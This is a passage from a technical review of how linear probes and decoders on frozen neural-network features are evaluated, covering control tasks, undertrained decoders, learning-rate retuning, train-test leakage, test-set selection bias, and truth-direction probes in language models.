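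*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures what a network's features add to a baseline that the decoder already has. For language, the baseline was a set of word features that ignore context. After accounting for it, the paper found that properties such as part of speech were accessible in deeper layers than researchers had thought. For images, the baseline could be the features of an untrained network, so the score would measure only what the trained features add.

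### Why both decoders need equal training

Selectivity and the gain over an untrained baseline are differences between two scores, so undertraining either decoder distorts them. Random labels may take longer to learn than real ones, so a short epoch cap could stop the random-label decoder well before it converges, while the real-label decoder has nearly converged. The random-label score would then be too low, and selectivity would be overestimated.

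*Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) stops the control decoder after the same number of steps as the real one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* trains its control decoder with the penalty chosen for the real one. Both choices show how much a decoder trained with the real task's settings can memorize, but it might memorize more with settings tuned for the control task. Measuring that maximum requires tuning the control decoder separately, with the same stopping rule and the same number of settings to try. If selectivity is high with shared settings but low after separate tuning, the high selectivity depended on how the decoder was trained.

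Untrained baselines are even more sensitive to shared settings, because training can change the scale of the features. If the useful features of an untrained network are a tenth as large as those of the trained one, plain gradient descent needs about a hundred times as many steps to fit a decoder to them. If both decoders have the same epoch limit, the untrained baseline could then be too low, and the apparent benefit of training would partly reflect the difference in scale.

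Hermann and Lampinen reduced this risk by training each decoder for 250 epochs at 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and keeping the one with the highest validation accuracy. However, they normalized the images only for the trained networks, not for the untrained ones. The search over learning rates probably compensated for much of the resulting difference in scale, and repeating the untrained test with normalized images would show whether any effect remained.

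## Experiments that vary how the decoder is trained

Training a decoder for longer, or at a better learning rate, can raise its score. It can also change which of two networks scores higher, or overturn a conclusion such as "this method improves the features". These effects can occur separately. If every network gains five points, the ranking stays the same, but if only one network gains a single point, a close ranking can reverse.

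Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use an equation that shows when unfinished training can change a ranking. It divides a decoder's expected cross-entropy loss on new data into three terms:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

Here T stands for the labels and R for the features. The entropy H(T) is the lowest average loss possible without seeing the features. The mutual information I(T; R) is the most the features could reduce that loss. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the loss the decoder adds because its probabilities differ from the best ones the features allow.

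Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so that H(T) is ln 10, or 2.30. Network A's features hold 2.10 units of information about the classes, and network B's hold 2.00. Ideal decoders would have losses of 0.20 and 0.30, so A would rank first. If both decoders stop with a shortfall of 0.25, A still ranks first. If A's decoder has a shortfall of 0.25 and B's only 0.05, the losses are 0.45 and 0.35, and B ranks first. Unfinished training can reverse the ranking only if A's shortfall exceeds B's by more than A's advantage in information, which is 0.10 here.

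If part of the class information is not linearly readable, training a linear decoder to convergence can reduce its shortfall but not eliminate it.

### Training for 500 epochs on ImageNet

In image research, Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, tested how long an ImageNet decoder needs. They pretrained networks without labels on four tasks:

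- **Rotation:** recognize how far an image has been turned.
- **Relative patch location:** tell where one patch of an image lies relative to another.
- **Exemplar:** recognize altered versions of the same image.
- **Jigsaw:** work out the arrangement of nine shuffled patches.

They then froze each network and trained linear decoders on it with SGD, using an initial learning rate of 0.1 and, for Rotation, batches of 2,048 images. In every run, they cut the learning rate tenfold after 30, 120 or 480 epochs and again 20 epochs later, then ended training after another 20 epochs.

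The longest schedule, of about 500 epochs, gave the highest accuracy. Kolesnikov and colleagues report that all four tasks needed a very large number of epochs to reach top accuracy. They plot the gains as curves but do not state their sizes in the text. They conclude that papers need to report the SGD settings of their decoders.

The theory of slow directions may explain why the timing of the learning-rate cut matters so much. Under plain gradient descent, progress along a direction depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and each epoch after a tenfold cut adds a tenth as much to that sum as an epoch before it.

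| First cut after | Total epochs | Approximate steps | Learning rates summed over epochs | Share of the sum after the first cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 epochs | 70 | 42,000 | 3.22 | 7% |
| 120 epochs | 160 | 96,000 | 12.22 | 2% |
| 480 epochs | 520 | 313,000 | 48.22 | 0.5% |

The longest schedule takes about 7 times as many steps as the shortest, but its summed learning rate is 15 times as large. With squared loss, a direction that is 20% fitted under the shortest schedule would be 96% fitted under the longest. The last 40 epochs of the shortest schedule contribute only 7% of its summed learning rate, so the accuracy curve can look flat although the decoder is far from converged. A researcher who judges convergence from the end of such a curve may be seeing the effect of the cut in learning rate.

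These experiments clearly show a change in score, but the evidence on ranking is less direct because the text does not compare the order of the four tasks under the three schedules. However, Kolesnikov and colleagues scored their best networks with two different optimizers. For most of the study, they used L-BFGS with an L2 penalty and at most 800 updates, and tested on images held out from the training set. To compare their networks with earlier work, they used SGD with randomly altered training images, and tested on the official validation images.

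| Pretraining task | Best accuracy with L-BFGS | Accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 53.7% | 55.4% |
| Relative patch location | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Exemplar | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| Jigsaw | 45.4% | 44.6% |

The networks rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Rotation leads Exemplar by 6.0 points with L-BFGS and by 9.4 with SGD. The different test images may account for part of this change. Still, a change this large could reverse the order of two networks that differed by only one or two points. Kolesnikov and colleagues also replaced the linear decoder with one that had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which improved accuracy only slightly and left the order mostly unchanged.

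Their main conclusion does not depend on the long schedule. They raised the best score for Rotation from 38.7% to 55.4% and attribute the improvement to a better and wider architecture. The extra SGD epochs can explain only a small part of it, since L-BFGS already gave 53.7%.

### An early plateau in a language study

Zhu and Rudzicz found that decoders trained to predict parts of speech stopped improving much sooner. They used features from multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages, and tested English, French and Spanish. Most of their decoders had hidden layers. They tried more than 10,000 combinations of settings, including six learning rates and training limits of 1,500, 3,000, 6,000, 12,000, 24,000 and 96,000 steps, or no limit. For each run they kept the version with the lowest validation loss, then averaged the results over four random seeds.

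Stopping before 24,000 steps, or about four epochs, could make the decoders worse, while training longer did not improve them considerably. Without a cap on training length, 98.6% of the runs ended within 400 epochs, so some may have continued long after they stopped improving. A weight decay of 0.01 helped more than larger values.

This differs from the sweep by Hewitt and Liang, in which caps as low as 1,500 steps had little effect on selectivity for parts of speech. One possible reason is the learning rate, which Zhu and Rudzicz never set above 0.0001. If they used Adam, as Hewitt and Liang did, 1,500 steps could move a weight by only about 0.15. A higher rate might have reached the plateau earlier, so 24,000 steps is not a general minimum. The figure of four epochs here is also compatible with 500 epochs on ImageNet, where the decoder had to separate 1,000 classes instead of about 16,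 and the features and learning rates were different.

Zhu and Rudzicz judged their decoders against two controls. The control task assigns random labels, while the control function keeps the real labels but replaces the features with random ones. According to their algebra, the two controls should lead to nearly the same choice of decoder if the randomization is perfect and the shortfalls match. In that case, subtracting the real loss from the control loss cancels the shortfall and leaves the information in the features, plus a constant.

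They write that the two criteria "highly agree" in practice, but the correlations they report are low. They ranked all the settings by selectivity (in accuracy) and by the gain over random features (in loss), then calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish.

Zhu and Rudzicz defend these values as similar to the correlations between accuracy and loss within a single control, which they call strong baselines. But those correlations were only 0.06 to 0.18, so the similarity shows that all the rankings agree weakly. Many settings may have performed almost equally well, which would lower the correlations even if both criteria rejected the same bad settings. The finding about short training is more secure, because Zhu and Rudzicz observed it under both criteria. The claim that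 the two controls are interchangeable rests mainly on the algebra.

### Learning rates that suit one network and not another

A decoder can also perform poorly because its learning rate does not suit the features. In *Revisiting the Critical Factors of Augmentation-Invariant Representation Learning*, Huang, Kong and Zhang compared BYOL and MoCo v2, two methods that learn from unlabelled images. Both train a network to give similar features to altered versions of the same image, and MoCo v2 also pushes the features of different images apart. Researchers had usually pretrained MoCo v2 with SGD and BYOL with LARS, an optimizer for large batches that sets the step size separately for each layer.

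Huang and colleagues used a different decoder recipe for each pretraining optimizer.

| Network pretrained with | Decoder's initial learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 30 | 100 | 256 | Tenfold cuts after 60 and 80 epochs |
| LARS | 0.8 | 80 | 1,024 | Gradual fall to zero |

The decoder learning rates, summed over all training steps on ImageNet, total about 9.3 million in the recipe for SGD-trained networks and 40,000 in the recipe for LARS-trained networks, a ratio of about 230. Under plain gradient descent, the two recipes would train a decoder equally far if the LARS-trained features were about 15 times as large. Huang and colleagues find that the weights in LARS-trained networks are much larger. They trace this to batch normalization, whose parameters the LARS setup leaves out of the L2 penalty. Those parameters include scaling factors, which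 can grow and make the features larger.

With these separate recipes, the pretraining optimizer made little difference to the decoder's accuracy on ImageNet. An improved version of MoCo v2 scored 72.0% after pretraining with SGD and 72.5% after LARS, and BYOL scored 72.1% and 72.4%. The main experiments do not include swapped recipes, so they do not measure how much a mismatch would lower accuracy. Lee, Yoon and colleagues did swap recipes between other networks, and some scores fell sharply.

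Huang and colleagues tested a mismatch in fine-tuning, where the whole network continues to learn on a new task. On an object-detection benchmark, the improved MoCo v2 scored 77.1 after SGD pretraining and 62.9 after LARS, while BYOL scored 76.2 after SGD and 71.7 after LARS. They then rescaled the weights of the LARS-trained BYOL network to match the lengths in an SGD-trained one, keeping their directions the same. Its score rose to 76.6 with the same fine-tuning recipe.

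The rescaling experiment changed only the size of the weights, so it is good evidence against the suggestion from earlier comparisons that BYOL's features transfer poorly to new tasks. It is indirect evidence about decoders, because fine-tuning also changes the features.

### Published settings that needed retuning

Two papers from 2025 report that published decoder settings did not work well for their networks. In the first, *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning*, Weng, An and colleagues (2025) introduced ReSA, a method that groups similar images during pretraining. They trained each ImageNet decoder for 100 epochs with SGD, a batch size of 256 and no weight decay, but the best learning rate depended on the network.

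| Network | Pretraining images | Pretraining batch size | Best decoder learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset) | 128 | 5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 256 | 10 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 1,024 | 40 |
| ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer | ImageNet | 1,024 | 0.03 |

The highest learning rate is more than 1,300 times the lowest. The two ResNet-50 networks were pretrained with the same loss, and their accuracies differed by less than a point after 100 or 200 epochs, but their decoders needed learning rates that differed by a factor of four. Using the same rate for both could have made one network look worse for reasons unrelated to how well it had learned the classes.

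For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Weng and colleagues trained a different decoder with Adam for 500 epochs, which took less than a minute. When they applied it to networks from solo-learn, a public library of self-supervised methods, the scores dropped noticeably, but they do not say by how much. Their comparison table uses the official scores for those networks and their own decoder's scores for ReSA.

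This is fairer than scoring the other networks with a decoder that evidently did not suit them, but the ranked scores then come from different decoders. ReSA's lead on CIFAR-10 is small, at 93.53% against 93.10% for the next-best method. ReSA reached 93.89% at an earlier point in pretraining, so its own score varied by nearly as much as its lead.

A nearest-neighbour classifier supports the ranking more strongly. It labels each image by the closest training images in feature space, so it has no learning rate or stopping rule. With it, ReSA leads by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 on CIFAR-100. But the two classifiers measure different properties, and a large lead with nearest neighbours does not guarantee any lead with a linear decoder.

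In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taught networks to cope with noisy images by training them on cleaned-up images first and noisy ones later. They tested this curriculum on several self-supervised methods. For SimSiam, the learning rate in the published code was too small to train the decoder effectively, so they raised it to 2.34 after some experiments. For DINO, they used about 0.0007.

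They also varied the length of decoder training by network. In their ImageNet comparison, the decoder for DINOv2 trained for 25,000 steps and the one for SimCLR for about 112,600, because SimCLR usually needs more. On clean images, SimCLR scored 60.1% and DINOv2 79.0%. SimCLR's decoder trained for longer, so a short epoch cap probably doesn't explain its lower score.

Lu and colleagues do not report SimSiam's score at the original learning rate, so the size of that effect is unknown. At the new rate, the curriculum raised SimSiam's accuracy on noisy images from 64.8% to 65.7%. A gain this small could still come from the decoder's training if the curriculum only made the features larger. Retuning the decoder separately with and without the curriculum would rule this out.

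### A 36-point gain in seizure detection

The most thorough test of a conclusion comes from EEG research. Dani and Liebe (2026) studied two networks pretrained on large collections of EEG, called BIOT and CBraMod. They continued to train the last block of each network on unlabelled recordings from the dataset of interest, a step called adaptation, and then trained a decoder to detect seizures. On a dataset called CHB-MIT, they reported that adaptation raised BIOT's AUC from 46.9 to 83.1, a gain of 36.2 points, and CBraMod's from 54.1 to 83.7, a gain of 29.5. (AUC is given here on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance.)

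Johny and Sankoorikal found two problems in the released code, neither of which was a stopping rule. The code loaded the pretrained weights for adaptation only if the user filled in a setting that was empty in all the supplied configuration files. So by default, it compared a pretrained network without adaptation to a randomly initialized network with adaptation. With these defaults, the code gave BIOT a gain of 34.2 or 36.3 points, depending on the epoch used for scoring. It did not reproduce all the published scores, and Johny and Sankoorikal could not verify which configuration Dani and Liebe had used.

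When BIOT started from its pretrained weights, the gain disappeared (a difference of −0.6 points, 95% interval −3.8 to +2.6). Adaptation had also done almost nothing for the randomly initialized network, whose decoder scored about 90 with or without it. The reported gain was mostly the difference between random and pretrained features on the two patients in the test set. When the researchers tested five different groups of patients in turn, random features had no advantage on average, although the results varied widely between groups.

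The decoder's training still affected the size of the gap. Features from BIOT with random weights were 3.5 to 11 times larger than those from pretrained BIOT, which could help a decoder learn from them faster. On the original two patients, the adapted network that started from random weights scored 35.8 points higher than the one that started from pretrained weights under a fixed 10-epoch recipe. The gap fell to 11.4 points when Johny and Sankoorikal tuned the decoder for each network. The wrong starting weights made the comparison invalid, and undertraining the decoder roughly tripled the gap.

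For CBraMod, the decoder also read from the wrong layer. It used the output of the final layer, which reconstructed missing pieces of EEG in pretraining, instead of the features before that layer. Dropout was also left on. The table shows the effect of each fault when adaptation starts from the pretrained weights.

| Layer that the decoder reads | Dropout | AUC without adaptation | AUC with adaptation | Gain |
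|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features before the reconstruction layer | Off | 92.00 | 92.02 | +0.01 |
| Features before the reconstruction layer | On | 87.12 | 87.53 | +0.40 |
| Reconstruction layer | Off | 83.29 | 85.35 | +2.06 |
| Reconstruction layer | On | 65.36 | 74.04 | +8.67 |

With both faults present, adaptation starting from random weights gave a gain of 21.5 points. Loading the pretrained weights reduced the gain to 8.7 points, and also correcting the readout eliminated it. CBraMod then scored 92.0 without adaptation, higher than the 83.7 that Dani and Liebe reported with adaptation.

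The two faults probably reinforced each other. The reconstruction layer is nearly singular, so it shrinks some directions in the features almost to zero. A decoder needs very large weights to use the signal that remains in those directions, and the random variation from dropout can obscure that signal. Adaptation also retrained the reconstruction layer, so part of the 8.7-point gain may have come from repairing the layer that the decoder happened to read.

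### Gains that shrank when the decoder trained longer

Some smaller gains for BIOT remained after Johny and Sankoorikal corrected both faults, and these did depend on how the decoder was trained. They repeated the comparison with both versions of their tuned recipe, trying the same settings on the adapted and unadapted networks. They also added a second dataset, Siena, with 14 people. The table shows the gain in AUC from adaptation, and the network's features are identical across each row.

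| Test data for BIOT | Fixed recipe, 10 epochs | 16 settings, up to 200 epochs | 30 settings, up to 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, five patient groups | +1.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Siena, five patient groups | +9.2 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| Siena, filtered recordings | +4.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Original two CHB-MIT patients, input scaled as in BIOT's pretraining | +8.8 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

Tuning the decoders raised the scores sharply. On Siena, BIOT without adaptation went from 51.3, barely above chance, to 73.6. The 9.2-point gain from adaptation under the fixed recipe was therefore a difference between two poorly trained decoders. In two further tests with more adaptation, tuning cut the gains from 21.1 and 21.5 points to 2.4 and 3.1.

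Two controls suggest that adaptation mainly made the features easier for an undertrained decoder to use. When the researchers adapted BIOT on random noise instead of EEG, the gain on Siena under the fixed recipe was still 7.6 points, so most of the 9.2-point gain from adapting on EEG required no information about brain activity. When they standardized the features and still trained the decoder for only 10 epochs, the gain fell from 9.2 to 1.7 points.

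Tuning also changed which conclusions the data supported. Johny and Sankoorikal made 18 related comparisons between adapted and unadapted networks, covering both models and both raw and standardized features. To count as a demonstrated gain, a difference had to average more than 3 points and have a 95% interval excluding zero. None met this standard after tuning. In 12 of the 18, after a correction for overlap between the training sets of different patient groups, the data supported the conclusion that any effect was smaller than 3 points in either direction. The other six remained unresolved.

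The number of comparisons that support equivalence depends on the 3-point margin, which the researchers chose for the analysis and not for its clinical importance. Only 6 comparisons support equivalence with a 2-point margin, and only 2 with a 1-point margin. In the tested settings, the results rule out gains as large as those originally reported, but adaptation may still have smaller benefits.

Even the longer search did not guarantee convergence. None of the chosen decoders reached the 500-epoch cap, but 864 of 1,010 had a learning rate or weight decay at the edge of the search range, and 428 used the highest learning rate available. A wider search might have improved the decoders further.

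To address this concern, the researchers fitted logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the same BIOT features until the slope of the loss was almost zero. They chose the penalty on validation data and ran the fits for Siena and for the original two patients with rescaled input. All 840 fits converged. None of the eight comparisons showed a gain from adaptation or an advantage of EEG over noise. Five supported equivalence within 3 points. The other three, all on Siena, were unresolved, and one had an interval extending to a gain of 10.8 points. Like the tuned decoders, the converged ones showed no clear benefit, but a moderate benefit on Siena remains possible.

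These results come from two networks and one two-class task, in which about 1.5% of the test examples in the original split were seizures. Tuning may have less effect on decoders for balanced object classes, but Lee, Yoon and colleagues found a 25-point loss on ImageNet, so the effect can be large there too.

When the researchers replaced the fixed recipe with the tuned one, the ranking of pretrained and random features stayed the same in all 16 comparisons for CBraMod but reversed in 7 of 16 for BIOT. In six of those seven, the average difference between pretrained and random features under the fixed recipe had been at most 2.2 points.

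## Experiments that vary the held-out test set

A decoder's score also depends on how closely its test images resemble its training images. A decoder can score well by matching near-copies when both sets contain neighbouring frames of the same video, but to score well on new objects, it has to rely on properties shared by members of a class. Researchers have tested the same frozen features on easier and harder test sets, and in some studies the scores differ by more than ten percentage points.

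### What each kind of split tests

| Test images | What they share with the training images | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Other frames from the same stretch of video | Object, background, lighting and nearly the same view | The decoder can match near-copies |
| New views of familiar objects | The individual objects | The features identify each object from different angles |
| Familiar objects on new backgrounds | The individual objects | The features separate objects from their surroundings |
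| New objects from familiar classes | The classes and the style of the collection | The features group different members of a class |
| New objects from another collection | Only the classes | The grouping holds beyond one style of picture |

Only the tests in the last two rows show whether the features group objects by class, because in the others a decoder can succeed by recognizing individual objects. In collections such as ImageNet, where most photographs show different objects, a random split tests mostly new objects. With video or repeated photographs of the same objects, the researcher has to split the data by object.

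The random-label control works only with familiar objects, so measuring both a class score and a control score requires two test sets.

### Object classes in a child's head-camera video

In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) studied what a network can learn about objects from a child's everyday visual experience. They trained networks without labels on SAYCam, a collection of head-camera recordings from three young children. Their best method, temporal classification, cuts the video into segments and trains the network to predict which segment a frame comes from. They then froze the network and decoded 26 classes, such as ball, basket and car, from about 58,000 labelled frames recorded by one child, S.

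The labelled frames are one second apart, and a random half of them went into the training set. A test frame in the middle of a long run of labelled frames has a 75% chance of having at least one adjacent frame in the training set, and a 99.9% chance of having a training frame within five seconds. Orhan, Gupta and Lake therefore made a second version with every tenth frame, about 5,800 in all, so that neighbouring frames are ten seconds apart.

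*Online Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations and Categories* (2021) repeated both tests on several networks, including one trained with its own method, OUPN, which learns from video in its natural order. It trained the linear decoders for 100 epochs with SGD, using the best of three learning rates for each network, and also scored a nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Features | Linear, all frames | Linear, every tenth frame | Nearest neighbour, all frames | Nearest neighbour, every tenth frame |
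|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal classification, child S | 62.4% | 50.2% | 80.8% | 60.4% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 53.2% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 48.1% |
| OUPN | 44.3% | 30.3% | 64.4% | 36.5% |
| SimCLR | 37.2% | 26.0% | 49.1% | 28.2% |
| SwAV | 32.0% | 19.9% | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| SimSiam | 19.9% | 17.4% | 26.5% | 18.7% |
| Untrained network | 9.4% | 15.2% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

The stricter split lowered most scores considerably but did not change the ranking of the networks under either classifier. The paper suggests that the nearest-neighbour classifier generally did better because the video contains many similar frames. Consistent with this, the nearest-neighbour classifier's lead over the linear decoder on ImageNet features shrank from 19.4 points to 7.5 once most of the similar frames were gone.

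Near-duplicates may not explain the whole drop, because keeping every tenth frame also cut the training set from about 29,000 frames to 2,900. If the batch size stayed the same, the linear decoders also trained for a tenth as many steps. Training on 2,900 frames drawn at random from the full set would separate these effects from that of near-duplicates. The untrained network's linear score rose by almost six points. Neither fewer near-duplicates nor less training data readily explains this rise, so the decoder's optimization probably affected at least that score.

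Even the stricter split doesn't guarantee that the test frames show new objects, since a child sees the same toys and furniture for months. This split may also favour temporal classification. The best segment length was 288 seconds, so a fully labelled segment still contributes about 29 frames, half of them for training. If the child looked mainly at one object during a segment, a decoder could label a test frame by recognizing its segment, which is what the network learned to do. Splitting the frames by recording session would show how much of the 9.6-point lead over ImageNet features remains.

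### New objects, backgrounds and datasets

Orhan, Gupta and Lake also tested their networks on Toybox, a set of videos that shows 30 objects from each of 12 classes as they move and turn. They first split the data randomly, which tests the decoder on new views of familiar objects. They then trained the decoder on 27 objects per class and tested it on the other three, so it had to group a new airplane, for example, with the familiar ones.

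In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), one reviewer points out that features learned from the child's video beat ImageNet features on the child's own frames but did much worse on Toybox. The reviewer attributes the lead mainly to testing the network on the kind of data it had learned from.

On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a decoder reached 20.9% accuracy with features from a network trained on video from child S, and 1.2% with features from an untrained network. The trained network had therefore learned something from the video that was useful for recognizing objects elsewhere. The 20.9% may be an underestimate, because these decoders were trained for only 20 epochs, and Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer found that ImageNet decoders can keep improving for hundreds of epochs.

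Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, used newer training methods and nine evaluation tasks. Networks trained on child S averaged 70% of the score of the same architecture trained on ImageNet, while an untrained network averaged 19%. The tasks include several different splits:

- **Every tenth labelled frame from child S:** a random half for training and the other half for testing. This is the only task that uses the same kind of images as the networks' training.
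- **Konkle objects:** 240 categories of everyday objects on a white background, with 16 or 17 examples each. Half the images serve for training, so the test shows new examples.
- **CORe50:** 50 objects, each filmed against the same 11 backgrounds. The decoder trains on six backgrounds and is scored on the other five.
- **ImageNet with altered images:** 17 versions of the validation images, including silhouettes, added noise and changed colours.

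CORe50 is a good test of whether features depend on the background. Every object appears against every background, so a decoder that used only the background would score about 2%, the chance level. However, each of the 50 objects has its own label, so a high score shows that the decoder recognizes individual objects, not that it groups them into classes.

The networks trained on the child's video were more sensitive to backgrounds than the one trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had a similar weakness, so Orhan and Lake suggested that a network may need training images that show objects against many different backgrounds. The average of 70% would not show this difference.

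Later infant-video studies still combine familiar and unfamiliar data. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) uses both the labelled frames from child S and Toybox. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn to connect words and images from infants' video, includes both realistic and cartoon pictures to test whether learning carries over to a new style.

Changing the dataset does not always change the ranking of pretraining methods. Kolesnikov and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained new decoders on their features to classify 205 types of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. Accuracy was 48.0% for Rotation, 45.3% for Relative patch location, 42.7% for Exemplar and 42.2% for Jigsaw, the same order as on ImageNet. Because the decoders were trained on the scene images, this experiment tests whether the features suit other classes,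 not whether an ImageNet decoder works on new pictures.

### How near-duplicates distort scores

Leakage occurs when a classifier's training data contains information about particular test examples. It is easy to overlook in medical imaging, where several images often come from the same patient or microscope slide. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) tested two nonlinear classifiers on frozen features of blood-cell images. With a random split, their AUCs for detecting leukemia were 0.920 and 0.916. When no patient appeared in both training and test data, the AUCs fell to 0.880 and 0.878.

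The size of the effect varies widely between datasets. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) tested several network architectures on pictures of single cervical cells cut from larger images. In one collection, keeping all cells from the same parent image on the same side of the train-test split lowered accuracy from 97.14% to 96.18%, so the easier split had understated the error rate by a quarter. In the other, keeping all cells from the same slide together lowered accuracy from 90.48% to 78.40%. The gap was the same in a control with equally large training sets, so a smaller training set cannot explain the drop. The child-video comparison has no such control.

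Leakage can also make a more complex decoder look better than a linear one. *Refnd* (2026), which presents a method for splitting relational data, compared a linear model with a network that had hidden layers. Under a random split, the linear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.599 with the true values, and the network's had 0.664. Under the strictest split, the linear model scored 0.516 and was slightly ahead on average. A researcher who used only the random split might have concluded that the task needed a nonlinear decoder.

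If near-copies have opposite labels, leakage lowers the score instead. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used decoders to detect when a language model's memory conflicts with the text in its context. Its dataset contains each example in two versions, one with a conflict and one without. A random split often puts one version in training and the other in the test, so the decoder tends to give the test version the label of its near-copy, which is wrong. Accuracy at one layer was 24.4% with a random split, well below chance, and 56% when both versions stayed on the same side of the split.

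Splitting a video by time removes only part of the leakage between training and test frames, because characters, materials and lighting persist throughout a scene. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tested a network that separates surface colours from lighting. The network's image-quality score was 17.65 decibels with frames split at random, 17.28 when it trained on earlier frames and was tested on later ones from the same scenes, and 16.16 on new scenes. Splitting by time removed only a quarter of the difference between the random split and new scenes.

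Another way to detect leakage is to train a classifier without the images. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026) reports results for a classifier trained only on sensor readings recorded alongside photographs of crops. On one dataset, its macro-F1, which weights all classes equally, was 0.885 with a random split and 0.653 when no series of photographs appeared in both the training and test sets. Much of the random-split score came from recognizing a series, but the grouped-split score was still far above the 0.015 for always guessing the most common class. A grouped split can therefore leave other shortcuts in place.

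### Choosing settings on the test data

A score can also be too high because the researcher used the test images to choose the stopping epoch, learning rate or layer. Suppose several versions of a decoder all have a true accuracy of 70%. On 1,000 test images, chance variation in the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. The version with the highest score probably happened to suit those images.

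For K independent, normally distributed scores with the same average, the expected maximum is a known number of standard deviations above that average. The table shows how many percentage points above 70% the best score would be.

| Scores compared | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | 1,000 test images | 10,000 test images | 50,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
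| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,600 | 3.37 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The last row matches the earlier search over 16 learning rates and 100 epochs. The actual bias of that search would be smaller, because decoders from neighbouring epochs make mostly the same mistakes. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32. With 100 scores and 1,000 images, it falls from 3.6 points to 1.1. That could still reverse a close ranking, especially if the researcher searched many settings for a new network and only one for its competitor.

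A separate validation set removes this bias, because chance variation in the test images then has no influence on the choice.

On ImageNet, this separation takes extra work. The labels of the official test set are private, so researchers usually report accuracy on the 50,000 official validation images. If they also use those images to choose settings, they have no independent images left for the final score. Kolesnikov and colleagues therefore set aside 50,000 random training images, about 4% of the training data, as their own validation set.

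Voita and Titov (2020) took similar care in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* when they repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment. Hewitt and Liang had reported accuracy on the development set, but Voita and Titov considered test scores more reliable because the development set also determined when training stopped.

The bias was probably small in this case because the development set contains 40,117 words. If the words were independent, an accuracy score of 97% would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 points, and the best of 100 independent scores would be only about 0.2 points too high. Words in the same sentence are related, so the bias could be larger, but it is unlikely to matter compared with a selectivity of 26 points.

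Researchers can also introduce this bias when they choose the network itself. Orhan, Gupta and Lake picked their best network by its accuracy on the evaluation tasks, so its score on those tasks is probably somewhat too high.

In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026), the researchers fixed the network version, the preprocessing and the definitions of the test measures before they opened the test file, and they evaluated the network on it once. The code for their later analyses blocked access to the test data.

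### Decoders for truth that failed on new data

Even a clean test set can give false confidence if it resembles the training data too closely. The clearest recent examples come from decoders trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a decoder trained on simple factual statements was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards when tested on similar statements. On negated statements of the same kind, its AUC in layers 4 to 10 was about 0, so it ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. This would happen if the decoder detected whether a subject and description belong together, regardless of the word "not". It would then rate "Paris is not in France" as true.

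The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who chose the first layer with a nearly perfect score would have picked one where the decoder failed on negation. The validation data used to choose a layer must therefore include the kind of change the decoder will later face.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found similar failures in Llama-3.3-70B, a larger language model. Decoders had AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but the AUC of one trained on a particular type of lying fell to about 0.28 on another dataset. A decoder trained on all the types together did well on every dataset. A single linear readout could therefore work across the datasets, but training on one type of lying did not produce it.

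How well such decoders transfer also depends on the model and on how different the new data are. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that decoders generalized across negation on all six topics in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but on none in the older and smaller Llama-2-7B. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that transfer between whole tasks generally failed. Decoders with more similar weights transferred better (correlation 0.59).

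A decoder can fail on new data even when the features still contain the information it was trained to read. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) distinguished this case from one where the information is missing, using a robot-control model. They decoded the positions of the robot's gripper and the object it handled in three ways: training and testing on familiar scenes, training on familiar scenes and testing on altered ones, and training and testing on altered scenes.

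The transferred decoder was the worst of the three in 96.6% of comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. For the object, it typically did worse than always guessing the average position. Training decoders on the altered scenes partly restored performance, so the features still held position information, but decoding it required different weights.

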